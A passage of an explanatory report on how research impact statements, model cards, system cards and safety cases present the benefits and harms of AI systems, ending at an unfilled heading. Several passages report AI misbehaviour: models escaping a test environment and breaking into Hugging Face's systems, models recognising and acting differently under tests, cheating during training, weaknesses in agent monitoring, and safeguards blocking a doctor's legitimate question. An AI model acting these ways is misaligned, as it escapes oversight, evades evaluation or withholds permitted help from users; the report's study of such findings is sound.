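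Some researchers took a possible harm seriously but kept quiet about it. A junior researcher in industry was working on software that swaps faces and worried about how users under 18 might misuse it. The researcher said nothing, not wanting to be a "buzz killer" when the manager was so excited. Another said that after a company laid off researchers who worked on AI ethics, colleagues became reluctant to raise possible harms with their managers. Two academics discovered harms after publication and wanted to report them, but they could not revise their papers without retracting them or adding substantial new research.

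An expert who took part in the study by Deng and colleagues reported that impact assessments at one organisation improved drastically once researchers learned that their managers and some senior executives would read them. Researchers may work harder when they have such readers, but they may also be more careful about what they admit. The expert was describing quality in general, so the remark does not show whether the researchers reported more harms.

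Interviews are probably better at revealing harms that researchers chose not to mention than harms they failed to imagine, because nobody can remember a harm that never occurred to them. Both studies also asked mainly about negative consequences, without matching questions about benefits. A researcher who had never looked for harms might have been just as unable to name an unexpected benefit. The interviews therefore support several explanations for why harms are missing from published statements, but they cannot show how much each contributes.

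### Habits from grant applications

Experience with grant applications, rather than imagination or fear, may explain why authors emphasised benefits in 2020. Many scientists had already written about "broader impacts" when applying for money, and the US National Science Foundation uses that phrase for one of its two criteria for proposals. In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) observe that funders tend to ask about public benefit and the needs of society, which gives applicants little reason to mention harms. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that some NeurIPS authors confused the conference's new requirement with the funders' familiar one.

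The explanation is plausible, and one academic interviewed by Do and colleagues said that researchers typically describe the impact of their work positively in grant applications. It would account for authors who wrote only about benefits despite an instruction to discuss both benefits and harms. It fits less well with the pre-2020 papers Birhane studied, whose authors mentioned social needs more often than harms even though no conference had asked them about broader impacts.

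Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment by Owen and Goldberg in which a British research council asked nanoscience researchers only about the risks of their work. As part of their funding applications, the researchers had to list any potential effects on the environment, health or society and any ethical concerns. Most listed fairly minor risks, such as laboratory accidents. Very few mentioned effects on the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society.

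In later interviews, these applicants said they had lacked guidance on how to assess impacts and felt "out of their depth". Those who considered larger effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines. Habit can therefore explain why researchers add benefits that nobody requested, but not why they leave out harms when a form asks only for harms. Nanoscience is a different field, and people competing for money have a reason to understate their risks, but the applicants themselves said they did not know how to do the task.

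A conference could easily test the influence of habit by asking half of its authors for a "broader impact statement" and the other half for "possible benefits and harms", with the same instructions and word limit. If habit is the cause, authors should list more benefits under the first title, and the difference should appear mainly among those who have applied for grants. New doctoral students should respond to both titles in much the same way.

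### What the forms ask

The requirements described so far ask quite different questions, so their answers would differ even if the same person filled in all of them.

| Form | What it asks about benefits | What it asks about harms |
|---|---|---|
| Typical grant application | How the research will help society | Usually nothing |
| Risk register for British nanoscience grants | Nothing | Any environmental, health, societal or ethical concern |
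| NeurIPS statement, 2020 | Positive outcomes | Negative outcomes |
| NeurIPS checklist, 2021 | Nothing | Whether the authors discussed potential negative impacts |
| Societal Impact Assessment template | The best case for everyone affected | Limitations of the research, and harm from accidental misuse, deliberate abuse and intended use |

Governments and companies have longer forms for systems that they plan to use or sell. Deng and colleagues describe questionnaires from the Canadian government and the US Chief Information Officers Council as tools to help organisations assess and mitigate the impacts of automated decision systems. The word "mitigate" suits harms better than benefits. Britain's National Health Service piloted an assessment whose stated aims were to maximise benefits and reduce harms. Microsoft requires its product teams to complete an assessment before launching any AI-based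 feature.

These organisations wrote their forms for systems with a known use. Deng and colleagues wanted a form for research, whose uses are harder to predict, so they developed the Societal Impact Assessment template with 16 experts and the 25 researchers they had interviewed. It has 16 questions in four parts. The researcher describes, in order, the project, its intended uses, its potential impact and what to do about the harms.

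In the part on impact, the researcher first identifies the people and institutions that the research might affect, including those who will never use it. The researcher then describes the best outcome for all of them before turning to harms. The template gives examples of harms from three sources, which are accidental misuse, deliberate abuse and use exactly as intended. The last category addresses a gap in the NeurIPS statements, where authors often blamed malicious users. Finally, the researcher considers how likely each harm is, how large it would be, whether it would fall mainly on a few people and how soon it might happen.

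According to query theory, putting benefits first might make harms harder to think of. The template lessens this problem by leaving its three sections on impact unnumbered and reminding researchers that they can complete them in any order. By contrast, Deng and colleagues cite the Canadian and American questionnaires among forms that take people through the questions in order. About half of the people who tried the template moved back and forth between the sections on impact, and some wanted more help doing so. One suggested a table with a row for each affected group.

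Fifteen research interns at a technology company tried the template for a week on their own projects. On average, they spent 81 minutes on it and wrote about 800 words, nearly five times the length of an average NeurIPS statement. They rated it almost equally helpful for identifying positive impacts (4.00 out of five on average) and negative ones (4.07). One intern had assumed that the technology they were developing for blind people could do no harm. After completing the template, the intern had found several unintended consequences and planned to change the design.

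The trial had no comparison group, and the interns themselves judged how useful the template was. The researchers also chose not to analyse the answers, because doing so would have revealed details of unpublished projects. Nobody therefore knows how many benefits and harms the interns listed, or whether an outside expert would have considered the harms important. The similar ratings also do not show that benefits and harms were equally easy to imagine, since the interns rated how much the template helped, not how hard the task was.

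Eight of the 15 interns were neutral or negative about using the template again, partly because of its length. One said it was too long to fill in voluntarily, but would be worth completing if the team were going to discuss the answers at a meeting. Many of the researchers who helped design the template liked the questions about positive impacts and limitations because they could use the answers directly in a paper. Removing the questions about benefits would leave more time for harms, but fewer researchers might complete the form without that incentive.

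## Model cards and system cards

Impact statements mostly reach other researchers, but people deciding whether to use a system may read its model card or system card. The clinic's manager will probably never read the papers behind the drafting tool. If the tool's card describes how it can help her staff but not how it could hurt a patient, she may buy it on that basis.

Anyone who shares a model online can write a model card alone, in a few lines, while a leading company's system card draws on several teams and can run to hundreds of pages. A document's title does not reliably show which kind it is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that people often call the long reports "model cards" too, and that each kind of card tends to include material meant for the other.

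### Model cards before ChatGPT

Most counts of model cards use Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models there on 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. Fewer than half had a card, but the 32,111 that did accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. Each card was searched for keywords that indicate standard sections.

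| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers were more than four times as likely to describe how they had trained a model as to describe its limitations. They were even less likely to include test results, which a developer trying to promote a model would presumably put first. The pattern looks more like developers recording what they already knew, such as the training settings, than like promotion.

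The closest thing to a count of benefits and harms comes from the sections on uses. Liang and colleagues sorted their sentences by topic and found that 58.2% of these sections described what the model was for, while 8.1% described misuse or unsuitable uses. This ratio of about seven to one does not compare benefits with harms, because a stated use is not necessarily a benefit. For example, one stated use was generating tweets about Indian politics. The card's author may have had a benefit in mind, but the description doesn't identify anyone who would be better off, and some readers would consider this use harmful.

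Some warnings appear in a limitations section instead. Among the cards with this section, 30.1% discussed problems with the data and 27.2% problems with the model. Only 11.6% contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was not a clinical diagnostic tool, but the figure was 89.2% among the 100 most downloaded models.

Hugging Face had also asked its users which sections were hardest to write, and they named limitations and uses. This is unusually direct evidence of which sections take the most effort. Authors apparently found it difficult to describe what would happen, good or bad, once other people had the model.

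### Newer counts

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards of various kinds. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and test metrics. About 65% covered safety evaluation, about 60% bias, and about 60% uses for which the model was unsuitable. Only about 20% covered interpretability, or how people can understand the way the model reaches its answers. According to the paper, coverage of safety-critical topics often falls below 50%, but of the percentages it gives, only the one for interpretability is that low.

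These figures are much higher than those from 2022, but they don't establish that cards have improved. The researchers counted a topic as present even if the card only mentioned it, and they found that many mentions of safety and bias were superficial. They also found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, so a keyword search like the one in 2022 could easily miss a warning under an unusual heading.

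In *Learning From the Best* (2026), Wu, Yang and colleagues studied 66,909 Hugging Face models and read the cards of 18 popular ones. A keyword check found a section on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse in 12 of the 18. With so few cards, the true share among popular models could be from about 41% to 87%. The check put intended use and risk in the same category, so a card that explained only what the model was for would have counted. Code appeared in 17 of the 18 cards.

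*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger sample, the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card and 376 (75.2%) had some material specifically about safety. Information security came up in 288 cards, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers in 256, and harmful bias in 183. These are again keyword counts, which may not distinguish a warning about chemical weapons from the name of a chemistry test. Many cards contained only a general disclaimer that the model might produce harmful content, and didn't describe how anyone had tested it or what had gone wrong.

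Chae and colleagues also found that a model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how many of these keywords its card contained. The developer mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to have many, while those for Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, had few. If companies have house styles, the harms a card lists may depend more on the company's template than on what the card's author could imagine.

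### What a missing limitations section shows

Suppose the drafting tool's vendor started from a small open model whose card has only three sentences. They give the name of an older model it was built from, the source of the patient messages used for training, and the number of passes over the data. The card mentions no foreseeable harms or benefits, so it leaves out both the chemotherapy patient and the doctor who goes home less tired. Omitting the harms may be a serious failure to warn people, but the card doesn't favor benefits over harms.

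None of these four studies counted benefits, so they can't show an imbalance between benefits and harms. A set of 100 cards in which 17 discuss limitations would lean towards benefits if 80 named a benefit, but towards harms if only five did. Mamirov and colleagues went on to design a scoring system for documentation that gives 45% of the marks to safety evaluations and critical risks and 5% to the main intended uses. It has no marks for benefits, so a developer could get full marks without explaining how the model would help anyone.

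Even a card with a limitations section may not describe a harm. In 2022, one limit that developers commonly mentioned was the longest text a model could read, for example 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. To see the harm in this, someone has to work out that a patient might write a long message, that the software would cut off the end, and that the last line might be the one about shivering. The model's developer may not even know that a clinic is using it, so the vendor and the clinic are better placed to identify both the harm and the benefits.

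It doesn't take long to write a fuller card. Liang and colleagues had a Hugging Face employee write cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card was about 600 words long and took about 40 minutes. Weekly downloads of these models then rose moderately compared with those of 92 similar models that the researchers had left alone. This is some evidence against the idea that developers omit limitations because candour would drive users away. But the new cards also explained how to use the models, and the researchers could not separate the effect of the warnings from that of the instructions.

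### What system cards contain

System cards are much more thorough about safety. Mamirov and colleagues compared the documentation for several leading models at the end of 2025:

- **OpenAI's GPT-5** had the most extensive safety evaluations. They covered biological risks, cybersecurity, deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and several outside organisations had red-teamed the model.
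- **Anthropic's Claude 4.5** had the most detailed reporting on the whole system. It covered the risks of letting the model act on its own, attempts to align it with its developers' intentions, cheating on tasks, and the model's own welfare.
- **Google's Gemini 3** had sections on safety evaluations and on the most severe risks, alongside training data, architecture and sustainability.

Anthropic's cards from 2026 follow a similar pattern. The June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 was 319 pages long, according to the commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions followed in September. The summary in the September card lists the model's strengths in one sentence, which names coding, knowledge work, problem-solving, mathematics and science. It then covers the dangers by area, including biology, cybersecurity and the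 use of AI to speed up AI research.

Model cards often omit harms, but system cards may well emphasise them more than benefits. This is an impression from the cards' contents, since no study seems to have counted the harms and benefits in system cards.

A count would be difficult partly because system cards report many capabilities, and a capability is not yet a benefit. One chapter of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 has at least 17 sections and includes results on Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending business. A researcher who counted every good score as a benefit might conclude that the card leaned towards benefits, while one who looked for stories about benefits might find hardly any.

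The same result can also be evidence of both benefits and harms. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card for Anthropic's next release, quotes results from a trial in which teams used Mythos 5.2 for difficult scientific work. In a scenario involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without it would have taken 15 working days. However, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

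Anthropic included this trial in its assessment of biological threats because someone trying to make a weapon might get similar help. But doctors have used bacteriophages to treat infections that resist antibiotics, so a hospital laboratory might see the time saved as a benefit. A fair count of benefits and harms would need a category for results that could be both.

### Rules that require risk content

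Law is one reason to expect system cards to emphasise harms. The European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) require developers of the most powerful models to disclose safety risks. According to Chae and colleagues, the thresholds are 10²⁵ training operations in Europe and 10²⁶ in California. Most models on Hugging Face are presumably far too small to meet either threshold, which helps explain why their cards vary so much.

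California's legislators wrote into the law their finding that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". They concluded that the government and the public therefore needed mandatory, standardised reports. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a collection of safety rules and cases, reproduces the finding.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the resulting duties. SB 53 requires developers to assess and manage the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally, and to submit quarterly summaries of these assessments. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for a model report that includes how the developer has used the model and how it expects people to use it. Describing expected uses is the closest any of these duties comes to covering benefits.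 A developer that did only what these duties require would produce documents mostly about harms, even if its staff found benefits much easier to imagine.

These duties cover some harms more than others. A rule about catastrophic risk gives a company reason to write about biological weapons, but not about one patient who waits until morning. Developers also send some of these reports privately to regulators, so the public does not see all the results. Charnock and colleagues add that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what developers should disclose about models they use internally, or which parts they should publish.

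### A launch post beside its card

A company usually announces a new model in a blog post on the day it releases the system card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and is available to everyone. The post's introduction and the system card, as Mowshowitz describes and quotes it, illustrate how one company can divide benefits and harms between two documents, although a single release cannot show how common this is.

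| | Introduction to the launch post | System card |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Software migrations that were otherwise infeasible; three electronic devices designed from scratch; two open problems about black holes solved; a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalised in 30 hours | Help with reviewing literature and analysing data, reported in an assessment of biological threats |
| Harms | Misuse in cybersecurity and biology | Biological threats, cyberattacks, influence campaigns, hijacked AI agents, escapes from test environments, dishonesty and cheating during training, among others |
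| Kind of evidence | Individual achievements | Test scores, experts' ratings and comparisons with earlier models |
| People affected | Anthropic's engineers, scientists and mathematicians | Possible victims of attacks, users of AI agents and, in a section on welfare, the model itself |

The launch post's introduction is far more specific about benefits than about harms. It states that the proof took 30 hours but doesn't describe what misuse would involve or who would suffer from it, though a later section of the post covers safety and alignment. The card is far more specific about harms. Neither document says much about how people would benefit, because even the launch post's introduction describes what the model achieved without explaining whose life would improve.

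The evidence for benefits is also hard to compare with the evidence for harms. Anthropic chose the achievements in the introduction because they were impressive, and didn't report there how many open problems the model failed to solve. But many of the harms in the card come from tests with a fixed number of trials, so readers can see failures and successes together.

Tests exist for most of the harms in the card. The main exceptions among the topics Mowshowitz covers are behaviour that Anthropic noticed during pilot use and questions about the model's welfare. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) has a broader list, which divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, including effects on jobs and human autonomy in the last group. Most of the headings in Mowshowitz's commentary fall under malicious use or malfunctions, and none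 is about jobs or autonomy. The card may still discuss them, since Mowshowitz concentrates on what is new. A doctor who gradually stops thinking through her replies would be losing some autonomy, and red teams also tend to miss slow harms of this kind.

The post may emphasise benefits and the card harms mainly because different teams write them. Mamirov and colleagues observe that safety teams in AI companies concentrate on risks, while communications teams handle public messages. If each team writes its own document, this difference will appear even if every employee could list benefits and harms equally well.

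### What developers leave out

The developer decides which tests to run, which results to publish and how much to explain. Even a card that is mostly about harms can therefore be selective, including the information that suits the developer and leaving out the rest.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the Mythos 5.2 card's treatment of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. According to cheema, Anthropic audited the model's behaviour and used tools that inspect its internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, an AI judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected something it did, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema argues that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour,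 or even whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model behaves badly in 1% of the conversations it classifies as tests and in 4% of the others. If it classifies 43% of the conversations in an audit as tests, the audit will find bad behaviour in about 2.7% of all the audited conversations (0.43 × 1% + 0.57 × 4%). The model rarely classifies ordinary users' conversations as tests, so those users will encounter bad behaviour almost 4% of the time. If the classification doesn't affect the model's behaviour, the audit's result will be about right. The rates of 1% and 4% are invented, and stand in for the information that cheema wants Anthropic to provide.

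Anthropic published the 43% even though it makes the company's tests look less reliable, so this is not a clear case of a company hiding a harm. Anthropic may not have known how to measure the effect. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder across the industry as models have become better at recognising tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed.

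Developers' reports of test scores are often impossible to check. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the combinations of a model and a test, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Where both the developer and an outsider had reported results, developers had filled in 0.0% of the fields needed to reproduce the test, and outsiders 16.6%.

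Two honest teams can get different scores for the same model if they give it different instructions or amounts of computing time, so different scores don't prove that developers exaggerate. But the lack of checking affects claims about benefits as well as safety, because many of these tests measure how capable a model is.

Some of the information missing from model documentation concerns harms. Mamirov and colleagues used a search engine and three language models to score the public documentation of 50 models. Each topic below was worth four points per model, or 200 in total. The models lost 148 points for missing information about deception, 124 for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 116 for child safety. The scores don't show how much developers deliberately withheld, because the software could have overlooked existing documents, and a developer that published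 nothing about child safety may have run no tests.

Developers also have reasons other than hiding harms to withhold information. Anthropic did not disclose Fable 5's parameter count, architecture, training data or training methods, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. These details would help competitors, but most are neither benefits nor harms. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a trade-off between openness, which lets outsiders hold a company to account, and secrecy, which keeps information from people who would use it to do damage.

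Concern for reputation is harder to defend. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may attract scrutiny from the public or regulators if they disclose that their models work with little human supervision. They suggest publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to trusted outsiders or officials, but concede that developers would still worry that regulators will dislike what they learn. Developers therefore have the strongest incentive to omit a harm when it reflects badly on their own conduct.

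### Outside assessors

Outsiders can look for harms that a developer has missed or would prefer to omit. Most have tested models through an external connection before release, but a newer arrangement gives them access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), by Charnock, Williams and colleagues, describes the first two attempts at this.

In March 2026, one staff member from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI after its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's computer systems. The assessors could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data.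 They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The first visit is fairly good evidence that a developer's own list of weaknesses can be incomplete even when the developer is honest. Anthropic presumably wanted its monitoring to work, but its staff had missed problems that one outsider found in three weeks. The second visit shows how much an assessment depends on access. The chief executives of both companies have since committed to hosting such assessors, in Anthropic's case continuously.

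Even if an assessor finds a harm, the developer may keep it out of the report. The paper on embedded assessments recommends that assessors publish detailed findings at least every quarter and keep editorial control. The developer could remove sensitive information, but not a finding that was merely unfavourable, and the assessors would indicate whether any cuts affected their conclusions. The EU's Code already requires its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, and an Illinois law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

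Outside evidence can also help readers challenge a developer's judgement. In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. Mowshowitz disagreed, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. On biology, he accepted the company's decision but wanted to know what result would have changed it. A developer could answer that question by publishing, before it runs a test, the result that would change its decision.

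The proposal for embedded assessments has assessors examine risks, mainly in monitoring, security and alignment, and includes no comparable role for someone who checks claims about benefits. If developers added the assessors' findings to their system cards, the cards would list more harms but no more benefits. That would help readers who worry that the cards omit harms, but a hospital would still have to rely on the developer's claims about much of what the model could do for it.

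### Standard fields

A standard form makes an omission easier to see because it leaves an empty box. Bogucka and colleagues propose a form with space for both benefits and risks for each of these groups: the organisations that use the system, the people it affects directly, and related institutions and environments. At the clinic, a row for patients would need one entry for what they gain, such as a fuller answer, and another for how they could be harmed.

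The form would also prompt a developer to consider benefits lost through caution. *Behold Mythos!* reports Anthropic's warning that Fable 5's safeguards were imperfect and could reduce its performance without good reason. For example, a doctor loses a benefit when her legitimate question about an infection triggers a biology safeguard, and a form that covered only misuse would have no obvious place to record that loss.

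But people can fill in a box without thinking. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact that Liang and colleagues found in 2022, software apparently generated 542 with standard wording. That works well enough for carbon emissions, which software can estimate from a training run, but the clinic would not learn from a standard sentence about harmful content that a draft might omit urgent advice. Developers can also keep a form accurate by revising it, as Anthropic did when it corrected the Fable 5 card, including its description of some safeguards, two days after release. But Mamirov and colleagues found that developers often fail to update a model's documentation when the model changes. If the vendor replaced the model behind the drafting tool in August, the clinic could be relying on a form that accurately described the old one.

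## Safety cases

The writer of a safety case, unlike the writer of a system card, has to argue that the test results are good enough. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. In Britain, new systems in defence, nuclear power and rail now need a safety case before they can go into use.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a top claim, which is that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues describe the best practice as dividing this into sub-claims, one for each known hazard, and stating what would count as dealing with that hazard adequately. The writer then gives evidence for each sub-claim and lists the assumptions behind the argument. One strand of a case for the clinic's drafting tool might look like this:

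| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The tool is acceptably safe for drafting replies to adult patients at this clinic |
| Sub-claim | Doctors correct at least 95% of drafts that leave out urgent advice |
| Evidence | In a trial, doctors corrected 38 of the 40 unsafe drafts that the manager had planted |
| Assumption | The vendor will not change the model without telling the clinic |

*Combining software evidence* states that a safety case needs evidence for its claims and an argument explaining how that evidence supports them. The 38 corrections, for example, support the top claim only if doctors are as careful on an ordinary evening as they were in the trial.

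### A good outcome in which nothing happens

A safety case need not describe any benefits. Its favourable stories are about harms that don't happen. For example, a draft leaves out urgent advice, but the doctor notices and sends the patient to hospital. The writer has to think of a harm before she can argue that it won't happen, so a safety case may name dozens of harms and still be much too optimistic. The number of harms is therefore little help in judging whether its writer leaned towards good news.

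The danger comes from starting with the conclusion. Suppose the clinic's manager writes down that the tool is safe and then looks for support. She finds that every doctor attended the training, the vendor's tests went well, and the doctors say they read every draft. All of this may be true. But nothing in the task prompts her to check the software's logs for how many seconds the doctors spent on each draft at the end of the evening. If she had begun by asking how a patient could get hurt, the logs would have been an obvious place to look.

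Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour evidence for what one already believes. It could affect the manager even if she found harms as easy to imagine as benefits.

### The Nimrod's safety case

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Escaped fuel had ignited on a very hot pipe. The Nimrod had a safety case, completed in 2005. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, examined why the safety case had not prevented the accident.

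The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote most of the case, a team at the defence ministry finished it, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that they widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The work became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and deliberately did not tell its customer how many. QinetiQ approved the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident.

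However, the fatal hazard, a fire from the hot pipe, was already listed as Hazard H73. BAE Systems had left it open and unclassified, and the ministry's team later rated it "Tolerable". People failed mainly at judging the danger and disclosing how much work remained, so the Nimrod is weaker evidence that harms are hard to imagine than it first seems. It is better evidence that people who assume a system is safe may not investigate a harm even when it is on their own list.

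In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) adds that hardly anyone at the Nimrod's base knew the safety case existed, although the crews and engineers there knew most about the aircraft. He lists a dozen common faults in military safety cases. One is that they become "self-fulfilling prophesies", because the writers argue that the equipment is safe without examining why it might not be. He had recommended calling them "Risk Cases" to remind people that the purpose was to manage risk. The ministry accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in the Nimrod Review, including a new approach to safety cases.

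An inquiry into a crash cannot show how often such assumptions do damage, because nobody looks as closely at the safety cases of aircraft that land safely, and some of those cases may be just as careless.

### Leveson's criticism

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson thinks the problem goes beyond one aircraft. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she uses the term "safety case" only for an argument for why a system is safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias among the problems she sees in such arguments. She also objects to the effort they take, and in MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* she describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe.

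There is almost no controlled evidence that safety cases make people overlook more hazards than other methods do. Habli and colleagues, who study safety cases, call the risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism. But they found little serious research on whether safety cases improve safety, and much of it relies on interviews and accounts of individual projects. Companies seldom publish their safety cases, and few would pay to assess the same system twice so that researchers could compare the results.

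*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes an experiment that tested whether the notation people use to write a safety case affects the structure of their argument. Hobbs later cited this work as "some evidence" that Goal Structuring Notation, a popular style of diagram, leads to confirmation bias. In this notation, the writer puts the safety claim at the top and works down towards the evidence. The finding concerns notation, so even if it is right, it doesn't show that an organisation would do better without a safety case.

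### The defenders' reply

Defenders of safety cases mostly accept that writers can be biased, but blame poor practice. Peter Wilkinson, who helped build the safety case systems for offshore oil and gas in Britain and Australia, replied to Leveson in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He says confirmation bias is why regulators in both countries put so much emphasis on challenging the cases they receive. He thinks Leveson relied too heavily on the Nimrod safety case, which he considers a "seriously flawed safety case model". He also points out that detailed safety rules are no easier to prove effective than safety cases, since they amount to a promise that anyone who follows them will be safe.

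Wilkinson cites a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that safety cases helped offshore companies identify hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. This suggests that writing a safety case can bring harms to mind, at least compared with not looking for them. But Vectra reviewed perceived benefits, and companies that have paid for a safety case may tend to think it was worthwhile.

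Engineers debated the same question on a mailing list. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, White (2014), who had written several safety cases, agreed that the writer sets out to argue that the system is safe, but doubted that this was a bias, because "you can only make a claim that the evidence supports". That rule would not have helped the clinic's manager, because her training records and survey did support her claim. Her mistake was not looking at the logs. Another participant had seen companies present the same case for the same equipment to regulators who required a safety case and to civil aviation regulators, and had noticed no systematic bias. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that a document's label may matter less than how people prepare it.

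The defenders are probably right that a good regulator can catch a one-sided argument. But the Nimrod safety case's faults had also appeared in another industry. Haddon-Cave notes that Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already criticised safety cases that companies wrote to satisfy regulations, often with outside consultants, and audits that checked only the paperwork. If different industries keep making the same mistakes, the method may encourage those mistakes. The defenders' reply also doesn't help where nobody can challenge the case, as at the clinic, where its only reader might be the manager who wants the tool.

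### Looking for hazards first

One remedy is to search for hazards before anyone writes the argument. Established methods for this include the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which companies in process industries such as chemicals use widely. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, describe HAZOP as a process that prompts analysts to think of what could go wrong.

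A team first describes what each step of a process should achieve, then asks what each guide word on a fixed list would mean for that step. At the clinic, one step might be that the doctor checks the draft and sends the patient the right advice that evening.

| Guide word | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| No | The patient receives no reply |
| Part of | The reply leaves out the instruction to go to hospital |
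| Late | The right advice arrives the next morning |
| Other than | The reply contains advice meant for another patient |

Assessors can use a system's purpose to start looking for benefits and guide words to start looking for harms. The third row also shows how a tool could hurt someone even if every sentence it writes is correct. But the team can only examine steps it has described, and a description of one evening's work could easily miss that a doctor's attention may fade over six months.

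The team then writes a sub-claim for each hazard it has found. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at York, advise the writer of a safety case to argue that "the risks are controlled", not that the system is safe, and to indicate where more work is needed. Haddon-Cave endorses this advice. A safety case written this way can include an unresolved hazard without contradicting its main claim.

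### Removing doubts one at a time

Another remedy, eliminative argumentation, reverses the writer's task. She lists reasons to doubt each part of the case and tries to eliminate them, and her confidence grows as she succeeds. Each reason for doubt is a defeater. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds, according to what they attack:

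| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example from the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Last month a doctor sent a draft that left out urgent advice, and nobody had corrected it |
| Undermining | The evidence | The doctors knew they were taking part in a trial |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | All the planted drafts were about chemotherapy, so the trial doesn't show that doctors would notice other omissions |

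Eliminating nine doubts out of ten does not make a claim 90% likely to be true, because the doubts may differ in importance. BAE Systems could have closed every hazard on the Nimrod except H73, and the aircraft would still have caught fire. The method also can't remove a doubt that nobody has raised, so an incomplete list of doubts can produce false confidence, as an incomplete list of harms can.

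The most concrete evidence for the method comes from BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system certified for safety-critical uses such as cars. Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, reports that QNX wrote six safety cases for the system between 2010 and 2016, all of which satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 case, QNX asked its engineers to argue that the system was unsafe, and they found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed. QNX could fix some of these immediately. For the others, it sent the certification body 13 requests to approve plans for fixing them.

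One problem concerned an automatic check for errors in code. Programmers had to publish its results whenever they submitted code for review. When the safety team asked whether they did so, they said yes, and a random audit supported this. When the team asked whether they could think of any occasion when they had not, some admitted that people did not always publish new results after revising the code. The programmers had worried about this for some time but had thought it too minor to report. The new question gave them a reason to mention the problem rather than helping them imagine it.

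QNX had no comparison group, and a seventh review of any product might find something new. Hobbs also says that ordinary audits could have found all the problems described in the report. But six earlier audits had missed them, so the change of question plausibly explains at least some of the discoveries.

### One defeater from start to finish

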